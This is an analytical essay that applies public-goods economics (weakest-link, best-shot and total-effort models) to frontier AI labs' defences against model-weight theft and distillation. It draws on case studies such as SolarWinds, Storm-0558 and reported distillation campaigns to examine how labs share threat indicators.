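Brundage considers a related objection, that a rival can replicate or distil a model cheaply enough to make theft unnecessary. He had not seen conclusive evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly on outputs from OpenAI's o1, but even if it did, R1 still performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. He expects that some weights will always be worth protecting, such as those that cost billions of dollars to train or were trained on very sensitive data. This seems right for the most capable models, but much less so for a lab's best closed model if it is only slightly ahead of the free ones. Such a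 lab could have poor security without being the group's weak point.

### An attacker who tries every lab

A state with a large intelligence service may not have to choose just one lab to target. *Blue versus Red* (Fultz and Grossklags, 2009) models an attacker who decides how many targets to attack and how hard, and who risks a fine if caught. When the defenders all have the same level of protection, as they do under the weakest-link rule, the attacker attacks all of them or none.

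Each extra target adds the same expected gain but a smaller increase in the chance of being caught at least once. Suppose each attack brings an expected gain of 2.5 and a 0.3 chance of being caught, and the fine is 10 regardless of the number of attacks. The expected payoff is then −0.5 for attacking one lab, −0.1 for attacking two, and 0.93 for attacking all three.

Two features of this model fit weight theft poorly. Fultz and Grossklags intend their treatment of penalties to describe home users and small organisations, whereas the main penalty for a state might be diplomatic. They also assume that the attacker gains separately from each successful attack, but if the labs' models are near substitutes, a second stolen model adds little to the first.

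An attacker who needs only one model could still try every lab to improve its odds. If the attempts in the example are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.712

compared with 0.6 from attacking C alone. Halving the attacker's chance of success at A would reduce this to 0.696. The same improvement at B would reduce it to 0.676, and at C to 0.496. Every lab's defences now matter, but C's matter by far the most, so theft prevention becomes a weaker-link good. A better-funded attacker does not overturn the case for helping the weakest lab first, at least when the models are of similar value.

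In *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, Kovenock describes an experiment on whether attackers who need only one success spread their forces across all the targets. When the side that committed more to a target was certain to win it, attackers concentrated on a single random target more than 80% of the time, as theory predicted. When committing more only improved the odds, theory predicted that attackers would divide their forces equally among the targets, but they still attacked a single target almost 45% of the time. The participants were not intelligence services, but the result is a reason not to assume that an attacker who could try every lab will do so.

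Frontier labs can't rely on attackers failing to find the weakest link, because there are only a few labs and each has something valuable enough to justify months of research into its particular weaknesses. By contrast, according to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), most internet users escape harm each year despite many insecure habits, because criminals who attack in bulk must make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than they are worth.

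### Learning where the weak point is

The discussion so far has assumed that defenders know how easy each target is to attack. In practice, a lab may learn where it is weakest only when someone breaks in. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore study this problem in their iterated weakest-link model, in which an attacker repeatedly uses the cheapest attack that still works. The defender has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost the attacker. After blocking two threats, the defender might expect the third to be the weak point when the fourth is cheaper, and money spent on blocking the third would be wasted.

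A defender can block many threats in advance, or wait to see which attack succeeds and then fix that weakness. Böhme and Moore show that waiting is sometimes rational even when effective defences are available, depending on how much the defender knows about likely attacks and how much it costs to upgrade defences later.

Suppose a lab has four possible weak points and an attacker can use only one of them, but the lab doesn't know which. Each costs 1 to fix. Fixing all four in advance costs 4, while waiting costs 1 plus the loss from one successful attack. The lab should wait if that loss is less than 3, as it might be for a minor fraud, but fix all four in advance if the loss is 50.

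The case for protecting model weights before a first theft is strong. A lab cannot undo the theft, and because much of the harm falls on outsiders, a lab that counts only its own losses may wait when it should not. The lab also learns nothing from waiting if it never notices the theft. Learning from experience makes more sense for less valuable material, or for attacks that a lab can stop partway.

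A lab can also pay testers to look for its weak points. Brundage wants well-funded testers to try repeatedly to break into data centres that hold important weights. In the example, a test that cost 1 and reliably found the weak point would bring the total cost to 2, without any theft. Real tests are less reliable, and a hired team may not think of everything that a leading state's hackers would try. A real intrusion at another lab could reveal some of what the testers missed, if that lab notices it and shares what it finds.

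## Why one lab's discovery of a campaign can serve all the others

An intruder leaves traces, which security specialists call indicators, and a lab that finds them can share them with other labs. Indicators include the network address an attacker connects from, the fingerprint of a malicious file, and habits that recur throughout a campaign (a connected series of intrusions by one attacker). An indicator that one lab finds works just as well at the others, so one discovery may be enough for the whole group, in which case a second lab that finds the same thing adds nothing.

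Wang and Zudenkova study this kind of public good, information that benefits a whole group once at least one member reveals it. In their model, a member loses more than it gains by revealing the information, so no member would reveal it if the situation arose only once. Frontier labs probably have more at stake, so the model below assumes that each lab would fund some detection even if it were alone.

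### When one lab does all the detecting

Let xᵢ now be lab i's effort at detecting intruders (the dᵢ of the maximum formula), and let P be the chance that some lab discovers a campaign in time. Assume for now that every lab hears of a discovery at once and acts on it, although real warnings take longer. Lab i's expected payoff is

vᵢP(max(x₁, …, xₙ)) − cᵢxᵢ

We use the same P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), cost of 1 per unit, and stakes of 20, 10 and 2 for A, B and C as we did for prevention, so that the results are comparable. A lab's stake is now what it gains if someone discovers the campaign.

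If B and C make no effort, A chooses as it would if it were alone. It supplies ln 20, or about 3.00, and the chance of discovery is 0.95. B then gets 9.5 without any effort of its own. B could raise the chance of discovery only by building a better detector than A's from scratch, which would cost more than 3.00 and gain B less than 0.5. C has even less reason to try. No lab gains by changing its effort, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

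A planner would also have a single lab do the work, because any effort below the largest is wasted. But the planner would count all three stakes and raise that lab's effort until 32e^(−x) = 1. This gives x = ln 32, or about 3.47, and a 0.969 chance of discovery. The labs' combined payoff would rise only from 27.4 to 27.5, whereas for prevention the same three labs could go from 13.9 to 21.9.

The loss is small because A holds 20 of the 32 units of stake, so what is best for A is nearly best for the group.

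If all three labs have a stake of 10, one of them supplies ln 10 and the chance of discovery is 0.90. The planner would choose ln 30, which raises the chance to 0.967. The shortfall is larger than before because the lab that supplies detection now ignores the two thirds of the benefit that goes to the other labs.

| Labs' stakes | Outside harm | Prevention: best equilibrium | Prevention: optimum | Detection: best equilibrium | Detection: optimum |
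|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.967 |
| 20, 10, 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.906 | 0.95 | 0.969 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.977 | 0.90 | 0.992 |
| 20, 10, 2 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.977 | 0.95 | 0.992 |

Hirshleifer claimed that free riding does less damage under weakest link than under best shot. Without outside harm, this holds for the identical labs, where prevention has no shortfall and detection falls about 7 percentage points short. It reverses for the unequal labs, where prevention falls 41 points short and detection 2. The basis for this reversal appears in Hirshleifer's 1985 correction, which redraws the diagram for two people with different preferences. The weakest-link equilibrium there is the most that the less willing person will contribute, which is below the efficient level.

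The stakes in the table are invented, but the reason for the reversal applies generally. The lab that cares most can act without the others under best shot, but the lab that cares least can hold everyone back under weakest link.

A fourth lab cannot improve prevention in this model, but it can improve detection if its stake is large enough. A newcomer with a stake of 5 would leave the chance of detection at 0.95, while one with a stake of 50 could raise it to 0.98 by taking over the detection work. If the labs are identical, newcomers don't change the chance of detection in the best equilibrium, but they raise the optimum because more labs benefit from each discovery. With ten labs that each have a stake of 10, the optimum is 0.99 and the equilibrium is still 0.90.

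### When the less able lab becomes the detector

In the short version of his paper, Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort and writes that only the agent with the highest benefit-cost ratio, A in the example, will contribute. But the best-shot game has a second equilibrium, in which B contributes instead.

Suppose B already supplies an effort of ln 10, about 2.30, which makes the chance of discovery 0.90. If A relies on B, it gets 20 × 0.90 = 18.0. If A makes its own stronger effort, it gets 20 × 0.95 − 3.00 = 16.0. A therefore does nothing. B has no better option either, because without its detector the group would have none. The labs can stay at 0.90 even though A would have been willing to reach 0.95 by itself.

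This could not happen if efforts added up. A would then add 0.69 to B's 2.30, raising the chance to 0.95, a gain worth 1.0 to A. B could cut back and let A fill the gap, and this would continue until A supplied everything. Under best shot, A cannot top up B's effort and would have to supply the full 3.00 itself for the same gain of 1.0.

Jhih-Hua Jhang-Li's 2006 lecture slides on Varian's paper show that the less motivated agent can be the only contributor if the other agent gains more by relying on it than by making its own preferred effort. In this example, A will rely on any lab whose stake is at least about 5. A detector built by a lab with that stake would have a 0.80 chance of finding the campaign, so the group's chance of detection could be 15 percentage points lower than with A's detector. C cannot be the only contributor, because A would get 10 by relying on C, compared with 16.0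 from its own detector.

The same thing can happen when the labs differ in skill. Suppose A and B both have a stake of 10, but a unit of detection costs A 0.5 and B 1. Their benefit-cost ratios are still 20 and 10, so the same two equilibria exist. If B is the detector, it spends 2.30 on a 0.90 chance of detection that A could have supplied for 1.15. According to Varian's summary, Hirshleifer found that efficient provision of a best-shot good generally involves only the members with the lowest costs, but the game does not guarantee that those members will be the ones who contribute.

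Which lab commits first can determine which one builds the detector. With the original stakes, if A commits first to doing nothing, B's best reply is to build a detector, and A gets 18.0 instead of 16.0. If B commits first to doing nothing, A builds the detector and B gets 9.5 instead of 6.7. Varian finds the same advantage in moving first when security depends on total effort, and concludes that the agent with the lower benefit-cost ratio should move first to maximize security. A government that wanted A to build the detector would therefore not want A to be the first to announce that it won't build one.

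A payment between labs can also settle which one does the detecting. If A takes over detection from B, B gains 2.8 and A loses 2.0, so any payment from B to A between those amounts leaves both better off. Cornes and Hartley show that transfers can sometimes resolve who contributes to a best-shot good and benefit everyone. B would need a way to check that A had built what B was paying for.

### When nobody knows whose job it is

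The discussion so far has assumed that one lab knows it is the detector and the others know they can rely on it. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) considers identical players who all decide at the same moment. Each wants to protect the group when nobody does and to stop when everyone does, so the players keep switching between the two. It would be stable for one player to protect the group while the others rely on it, but these players have no way of choosing which one. Frontier labs are at least few enough to talk to one another, and Grossklags and colleagues suggest that side payments or other coordination could help a small group, though they would be harder to arrange in a large one.

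Alternatively, each lab may vary its effort unpredictably. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Group efforts when performance is determined by the "best shot"*, analyse equilibria in which identical players randomise their effort in the same way. In these equilibria, as the number of active players increases, each tends to make less effort and the group tends to get less of the good.

For the three identical labs with stakes of 10, the chance of discovery is 0.90 if only one lab is active, but it averages 0.81 if two labs randomise and 0.76 if all three do. When all three randomise, each lab makes no effort about 32% of the time, and about 3% of the time none of them makes any. Each lab then gets 6.7 on average, exactly what it would get as the only detector, so it gains nothing from the possibility of relying on the others, because they may be relying on it.

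When labs can only guess at one another's efforts, it may be fair to describe their security budgets as random, even though no lab sets its budget that way. Adding more labs that might detect a campaign could then make the group worse off.

Knowing that others may act can weaken protection. *Are Security Experts Useful?*, by Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues, compares "naive" players, who protect themselves whenever their own expected loss exceeds the cost of protection, with "experts", who also consider what the others are likely to do. These experts understand how the players' security depends on one another, but are no better at the technical work.

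Suppose protection costs 0.2, and each of three players has an expected loss between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. One player's protection is enough for all three. If the players are all naive, the group goes unprotected only when all three losses are below 0.2, which happens 0.8% of the time. If they are experts who do not know one another's losses, the formula of Johnson and colleagues implies that each will protect only if its own loss is above about 0.58, so the group goes unprotected 20% of the time.

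If one expert plays with two naive players, the expert never pays for protection. There is only a 4% chance that neither naive player will protect the group, so even an expert facing the largest possible loss expects to lose less by relying on them than protection would cost.

This problem disappears when experts know one another's losses, because they can leave protection to whoever stands to lose most, and that player pays whenever its loss exceeds the cost. The chance of no protection then returns to 0.8%. Johnson and colleagues also describe a cooperative solution, in which the players pay for one player's protection in proportion to their losses. A would pay 20/32 of the cost of a shared detector, B 10/32 and C 2/32. This arrangement is fair, but if A already pays the full cost of detection, B and C have no selfish reason to agree to it.

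### The chance that at least one lab notices

A lab with modest monitoring may happen to notice an attacker that a better-equipped lab has missed. Under the strict maximum rule, the first lab's monitoring would add nothing, because only the best detector counts. Hirshleifer's description of best-shot situations allows for its contribution, since each person's effort has only a chance of securing the prize.

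Suppose that a campaign reaches every lab, and that lab i notices it with chance qᵢ, independently of the others. The chance that at least one lab notices is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

The next table compares this with the opposite case, in which weaker detectors notice only attackers that the strongest detector also notices. The group's chance of noticing an attacker then equals the strongest detector's.

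| Chances at five labs | At least one notices, if independent | At least one notices, if fully overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.869 | 0.8 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.934 | 0.9 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.883 | 0.8 |
| One third at each lab | 0.868 | 0.333 |

If the labs detect campaigns independently, raising the strongest detector's chance of detecting a campaign by 0.1 adds 0.066 to the group's chance, while raising a weak detector's chance by the same amount adds 0.015. An improvement at one lab helps the group only when every other lab misses the campaign, and when a weak lab improves, the strong lab would usually have noticed the campaign anyway.

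The larger gain from improving the strongest lab doesn't by itself justify concentrating on it, because that improvement also costs more. Raising a lab's chance of detecting the campaign from 0.8 to 0.9 halves its chance of missing it, while going from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces that chance by only a ninth. If each lab's chance of detection is 1 − e^(−x), where x is spending, the first improvement costs 0.69 and the second 0.12. Spending 0.69 on a weak lab would raise its chance from 0.1 to 0.55, and the group's chance to the same 0.934.

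This is no coincidence. With independent detectors and this formula, the group's chance becomes

1 − e^(−(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ))

which is the total-effort rule. Varian's equivalence is then exactly right. The equilibrium with the wrong detector also disappears, because A can top up B's efforts after all. So the case for concentrating money on one strong detector needs a further reason, such as overlap between detectors or a lab that can do the work more cheaply than the others.

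Overlap is plausible because labs that buy the same monitoring software or look for the same published indicators will tend to miss the same attackers. Grossklags and colleagues make the related point that when many users run similar software, an attacker can easily repeat an attack that has worked once, so the users' risks become correlated. In the last row of the table, five labs that each have a one-in-three chance of noticing a campaign are nearly as likely to detect it as the group with one excellent detector if they notice different things, but much less likely if they all notice the same things. Outsiders know too little about the labs' monitoring to say which case is closer to the truth.

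If overlap is considerable but incomplete, the wrong-detector problem may remain. Cornes and Hartley find that better-shot goods usually have several equilibria, which are the same as under best shot when the rule is close enough to the strict maximum. Relaxing the maximum rule slightly therefore matters less than relaxing the minimum rule did.

Labs might also each see part of a campaign and recognise it only by combining their observations. Grossklags and colleagues mention "the total of the three best shots" as a rule that might fit some real systems better than a pure maximum. Under such a rule, a group would need several good detectors, so A alone would not be enough.

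### The campaign has to touch a good detector

The chance that at least one lab notices a campaign depends only on the labs it reaches. If five labs have detection chances of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, an attacker who enters all five has a 0.869 chance of being discovered. That falls to 0.1 if the attacker enters only one of the weaker labs, because the lab with the best detection then has no intrusion to detect.

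Free riding makes this worse. In the equilibrium where A supplies all the detection, B and C have none, so an attacker who enters only C will go unnoticed, even though the group's chance of discovery in the model is 0.95.

A well-informed attacker can plan around a lab that is good at detecting intruders. In the earlier example of an attacker who might try every lab, the chances of a successful break-in were 0.1 at A, 0.2 at B and 0.6 at C. Suppose that A has a 0.8 chance of noticing an intruder, and B and C each have a 0.1 chance. Suppose also that all these chances are independent and that a discovery at any lab stops the theft at every lab.

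| Labs entered | At least one break-in would succeed | No lab notices | Theft succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| B and C | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| A, B and C | 0.712 | 0.162 | 0.12 |

An attacker who would be satisfied with any of the three models should avoid A, so A's detector helps protect A but gives B and C no warning. An attacker who wants something only A has must risk being detected there, and B and C can benefit if it is. A might also notice an attacker that hasn't broken in, for example one that uses A's model as a customer.

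The labs benefit if the attacker does not know which of them has the good detector. If the attacker thinks each of the three labs is equally likely to have it, the average chance of discovery at C is one third, and the attacker gives an attack on C alone only a 0.40 chance of success. But labs deciding whether to rely on A need to know how good A's detector is, and the more widely they share that knowledge, the more likely it is to reach the attacker.

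The minimum rule for prevention therefore most clearly fits an attacker who enters only the easiest lab, but the chance of detection then depends on that lab alone. The maximum rule for detection fits better when an attacker goes from lab to lab, because the best detector has a chance to protect all the labs.

The order in which the attacker targets the labs matters too. If the attacker reaches A first, A's warning can protect both B and C. If the attacker starts with C and has already copied C's weights by the time A notices the intrusion, the warning can still protect B but can only alert C to the theft.

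## What must happen between a discovery and everyone's protection

A discovery at lab A doesn't protect lab B until B's staff change something on B's own network. People at both companies have work to do before then, and the attacker carries on while they do it. The maximum formula leaves out this delay because it treats every lab as protected once the best detector has found the campaign.

### Six steps from A to B

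A's staff must first notice something odd, such as an administrator's account logging in at three in the morning from an unfamiliar address. They must then recognise it as part of an attacker's campaign, although most oddities come from faults or forgetful colleagues. Next they must extract and share indicators that are useful outside A's network, such as the addresses or files the attacker used. B must receive these while the attacker is still using them and before the attacker has finished at B. Finally, B must search its records for the indicators, block them and expel any intruder already inside.

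These steps form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. Let D be the chance that some lab notices the campaign and recognises it, S the chance that this lab then extracts useful indicators and shares them, Tᵢ the chance that they reach lab i in time, and Uᵢ the chance that lab i applies them properly. Each is the chance of success given that everything before it has gone well. The chance that the warning protects lab i is then

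hᵢ = D × S × Tᵢ × Uᵢ

Suppose A has the detector from the earlier example, with a 0.95 chance of discovering the campaign, and the other three figures for B are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. B's chance is

0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.20

The figures are invented, but they show how a chain of fairly reliable steps can produce a poor result. A flawless detector would raise B's chance only to 0.21, while increasing T from 0.5 to 0.75 through faster delivery would raise it to 0.30.

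Only the first four steps follow the best-shot rule. Someone has to notice the campaign, recognise it, extract the indicators and share them, but each step only has to be done once. A may have reasons to keep quiet, but if it shares the indicators, one message can serve every lab. Each lab then has to receive and apply them itself, and A cannot search B's records or reset B's passwords.

If the attacker needs only one model and can choose the easiest lab, the protection that a warning gives the whole group is therefore

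D × S × min(T₁U₁, …, TₙUₙ)

D can still come from the single best detector, but the last term makes the weakest link matter again. If B has a 0.7 chance of applying a warning and C has a 0.2 chance, the warning has only a 0.06 chance of protecting C. In the earlier example, an attempt had a 0.2 chance of success at B and 0.6 at C. If the warning works independently of the labs' other defences, it lowers those chances to 0.16 and 0.57. C goes from being three times as easy to rob as B to about three and a half times as easy. If C applied warnings as well as B does, the chance of success at C would fall to 0.48.

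C may also have little reason to improve. If acting on a warning would cut the chance of a theft by 0.1, it is worth 0.2 to C, whose stake is 2, and 3.2 to the three labs together. If acting on it also takes 0.5 worth of C's engineers' time, C will ignore the warning.

### Three discoveries and their delays

The discovery of the SolarWinds campaign is a good example of best-shot detection, because one company's investigation alerted all the other victims. On 8 December 2020, the American security firm FireEye announced that intruders had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. Five days later, it reported that they had got in by tampering with updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers had installed an infected version. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russian intelligence and counted nine federal agencies among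 the victims.

It did so about nine months after the first infected updates went out in March. According to Kim Zetter's 2023 reporting in Wired, the US Justice Department had already noticed unusual traffic from a server running Orion in late May 2020, but the investigators did not realise what they had found. A lab with excellent monitoring could likewise fail to recognise a campaign, and its observation would then help nobody.

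The other victims still had plenty of work to do after FireEye's warning. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy took over a web domain that the attackers' software depended on and used it to disable the original back door. FireEye cautioned that this would not remove intruders who had since installed other back doors, so each organisation still had to search its own network. FireEye also published more than 300 countermeasures to help others detect or block the use of its stolen tools, but a lab could offer nothing comparable for stolen weights.

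A Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to forge the tokens that let people into their email. The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, was the first to detect the intrusion, on 15 June 2023, and it told Microsoft, according to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Accused of Cascade of Errors in 2013 Chinese Outlook Attack* (2024) reports that the group had reached the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. It had access to some inboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

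The State Department found the intrusion because it paid for a higher tier of Microsoft's service, according to Fox Business' *Biden review board blames Microsoft for China hack that targeted US officials*. This fits the best-shot rule well, since one customer's spending on detection helped many others. Unusually, the discovery also led to protection for all the victims, because Microsoft ran their email service and could reject the forged tokens everywhere without waiting for each customer to act. Labs that rent computers from the same cloud provider might benefit in the same way if the weakness is in the provider's systems, but each lab has to fix weaknesses in its own.

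The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the case, found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The board did not treat the customer's vigilance as a substitute for prevention.

The third discovery came from an AI lab. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, was using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations. It published its report on 13 November. The group was not trying to steal Claude's weights, but the case shows that a lab can sometimes see one attacker's work against many targets at once.

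Anthropic's public report described the group's methods but listed no network addresses or file fingerprints. Readers could learn what kind of behaviour to look for but had nothing to load directly into their monitoring software.

| Case | Start of the attack | Discovery | Public warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Infected updates from March 2020 | December 2020 | 13 December 2020 |
| Storm-0558 | May 2023 | 15 June 2023 | July 2023 |
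| GTG-1002 | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 |

Private warnings can travel faster than public ones, so the last column overstates the wait for organisations that the finder contacted directly. The time before discovery is the more serious problem. In the earlier example, copying a model's weights at one megabyte per second took 23 days, and the SolarWinds and Storm-0558 attackers both went undetected for longer than that. At a tenth of the speed, copying would take 231 days, much longer than Storm-0558 went undetected but less than the SolarWinds attackers did. Slowing outgoing traffic therefore gives a lab more time to receive other labs' warnings, so spending on prevention can make shared detection more useful.

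### What shared indicators have delivered

Companies outside AI have exchanged indicators for years through free public lists, trusted groups and paid subscriptions known as threat feeds. Researchers have measured how much these feeds cover and how quickly they deliver indicators.

*Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of suspicious network addresses and 8 feeds of malicious-file fingerprints. Most of the network addresses appeared in only one feed. Even feeds that overlapped more than usual often shared only about 10% of their addresses.

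Paying for threat intelligence did not solve the problem. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the indicators of two leading commercial vendors with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. For 22 attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was between 2.5% and 4.0%. When an indicator appeared in both vendors' feeds, the second vendor listed it an average of one month after the first.

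A month is longer than the 23 days a thief might need to copy the weights. The vendors' delay suggests that a lab shouldn't count on a second observer finding the same indicator soon after the first. It doesn't measure how long a direct warning from one lab to another would take, because the vendors were competitors who found indicators separately.

The low overlap is relevant to whether detectors notice the same things. If two vendors search independently, the share of one vendor's list that also appears on the other's roughly estimates the share of all indicators that the other vendor sees. An overlap of 4% would mean that the other vendor sees about one indicator in 25. Five independent vendors who each saw 4% would together see about 18%, close to the 20% they would see if none of their findings overlapped. Coverage would then follow the total-effort rule much more closely than the best-shot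 rule.

This calculation probably understates how much each vendor sees. Vendors have different customers and may specialise, which would reduce the overlap even if each knew its own area well. Some of the entries could also be mistakes. And a group could be good at discovering campaigns but poor at protecting other labs from them, because discovering a campaign may take only one trace, while protecting another lab takes the particular traces that the attacker will leave there.

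The US government has tried to speed up delivery with Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service run by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It lets computers at companies and public bodies exchange indicators without a person forwarding them. In 2020, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, found that more organisations had joined but that the indicators often lacked the context participants needed to decide what to do about them. In 2024, the inspector general found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. CISA attributed the fall to one federal agency that had stopped contributing because of security concerns.

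If CISA's explanation is right, one contributor had supplied most of the material, as we would expect under the best-shot rule, and everyone lost it when that contributor left. The reviews contain much less information about how many attacks the service prevented. A count of indicators measures only how much arrived, and an indicator's value still depends on the last step in the chain.

Companies often handle that step badly. TechTarget cites a 2019 Ponemon Institute survey in which 85% of companies considered threat intelligence important to their security, but only 41% used it effectively to reduce risk. Bouwman and colleagues' interviews with 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence suggest one reason. These customers cared more about saving their analysts' time than about gaps in coverage, and they judged feeds mostly by informal rules of thumb. A lab with few security staff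 may therefore benefit more from ten clearly explained indicators than from ten thousand unexplained ones.

### Why indicators expire

An indicator is useful only while the attacker keeps leaving the same trace. A fingerprint identifies one exact version of a file, so an attacker can defeat it by changing the file slightly. Network addresses used to stay useful longer, because attackers rented their own servers and kept using them. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued with agencies from nine other countries, describes a major shift away from this practice.

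The NCSC believes that most hacking groups linked to China now route their activity through "covert networks" of hacked home routers, cameras and similar devices. One of these networks, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide in 2024. The attacker's traffic passes through several devices and usually leaves from one in the same region as the target. The traffic can look to the target like an ordinary customer's home connection.

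The operators keep adding devices as owners patch or replace the old ones, and several groups may use the same network. As a result, indicators of compromise (IOCs) disappear as quickly as defenders discover them, which the NCSC calls "IOC extinction".

If half the addresses in such a network changed every week, only about 5% of those on a list would still be in use after 30 days. Even a fresh list may not help much. If A records 1,000 addresses from a network of 200,000 and the attacker picks devices at random, the list covers only 0.5% of the addresses B might face. Using the list could also lead B to block innocent people, because owners still use their hacked routers and some covert networks have legitimate customers.

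A state attacker can use different addresses, accounts and malicious files for each target. According to Microsoft's January 2021 analysis, the attackers in the SolarWinds campaign deliberately avoided reusing file names, folder names and web domains from one victim to the next, and even from one computer to the next.

The earlier example of an attacker who enters all three labs shows what this precaution is worth. The attacker's chance of a theft was 0.12 when a discovery at any lab stopped the theft at every lab. With separate infrastructure, a discovery at A stops only the attack on A. Each lab then escapes theft with a chance of 1 minus the product of two figures, the chance that a break-in would succeed and the chance that the lab doesn't notice it. These chances are 0.98 for A, 0.82 for B and 0.46 for C, so the chance of at least one theft is

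1 − (0.98 × 0.82 × 0.46) ≈ 0.63

The attacker could already get a 0.55 chance by avoiding A and entering only B and C with shared infrastructure. Separate infrastructure is therefore worth paying for if it costs less than about 8% of what the weights are worth to the attacker. This seems a low price for a state that would otherwise spend billions of dollars on training.

An attacker's habits are harder to change than its addresses and files. An attacker who has replaced those may still work in the same order, move between computers the same way or look for the same kind of data, so a description of these habits can stay useful after a list of addresses has expired. But B's analysts have to turn the description into a search that works on B's systems, which takes more skill than loading a list.

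The NCSC's advice also leaves much of the work to each organisation. Besides constantly updated threat feeds, it recommends that organisations learn what their normal connections look like so they can spot abnormal ones, and that larger or more exposed organisations accept remote connections only from approved addresses. An approved list can block an address that nobody has seen before, which a shared blocklist cannot do. The faster indicators expire, the more a lab's safety depends on local measures like these, and the less a strong detector elsewhere can protect a lab that lacks them.

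### When no single lab sees enough

Distillation, the training of a rival model on a lab's outputs, changes the rule for the early steps of the chain. Instead of breaking in, a distiller sends the model a great many questions, usually through accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts, and can divide the questions among several labs. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that this can copy a model's core abilities without its safety measures. The harm to outsiders may therefore resemble that from weight theft.

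Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |
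| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The developers bought access from commercial proxy services, which resell it through large pools of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' questions with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. A single question might look harmless, and the pattern became clear only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

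NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September, describes the same problem across the industry. It names the three developers that Anthropic accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The US agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the advisory, the companies deliberately spread their requests over several providers and routes "to avoid single-point detection".

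The agencies therefore want AI companies, cloud platforms and the resellers that connect customers to many models to share data with one another. This would include network addresses, web domains, query volumes and timing patterns, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Combined, the data can expose a coordinated campaign that looks like isolated activity to each company.

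These are accusations, and some details in the advisory deserve caution. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not for the original R1. This error doesn't cast much doubt on the general pattern, which Anthropic reported from its own records.

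A calculation shows why pooling can matter so much. Suppose that, before looking at the traffic, the labs put the odds that a group of accounts belongs to a distiller at 1 to 100. Each of three labs then sees a pattern that a distiller is ten times as likely to produce as ordinary customers are. If the three observations are independent, each one multiplies the odds by ten.

| Evidence available | Odds of distillation | Probability |
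|---|---|---|
| One lab's | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Two labs' | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three labs' | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Each lab would probably leave the accounts alone if it had only its own evidence, but would have good reason to act if it had all the evidence. Multiplying the odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so detection depends on the sum of the evidence. Under the best-shot rule, the group would reach only 9%, the figure for its best single observer. Detection in this case is therefore much closer to a total-effort good.

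Varian's total-effort model doesn't fit this case exactly. In the model, one lab's extra effort can make up for another's lack of effort, but here A can't collect B's evidence, because only B sees B's customers. The labs also need some way to tell that they are looking at the same distiller, such as a payment method or proxy service that its accounts share. A careful distiller would use separate accounts and routes for each lab, and the labs may then not know which observations to combine.

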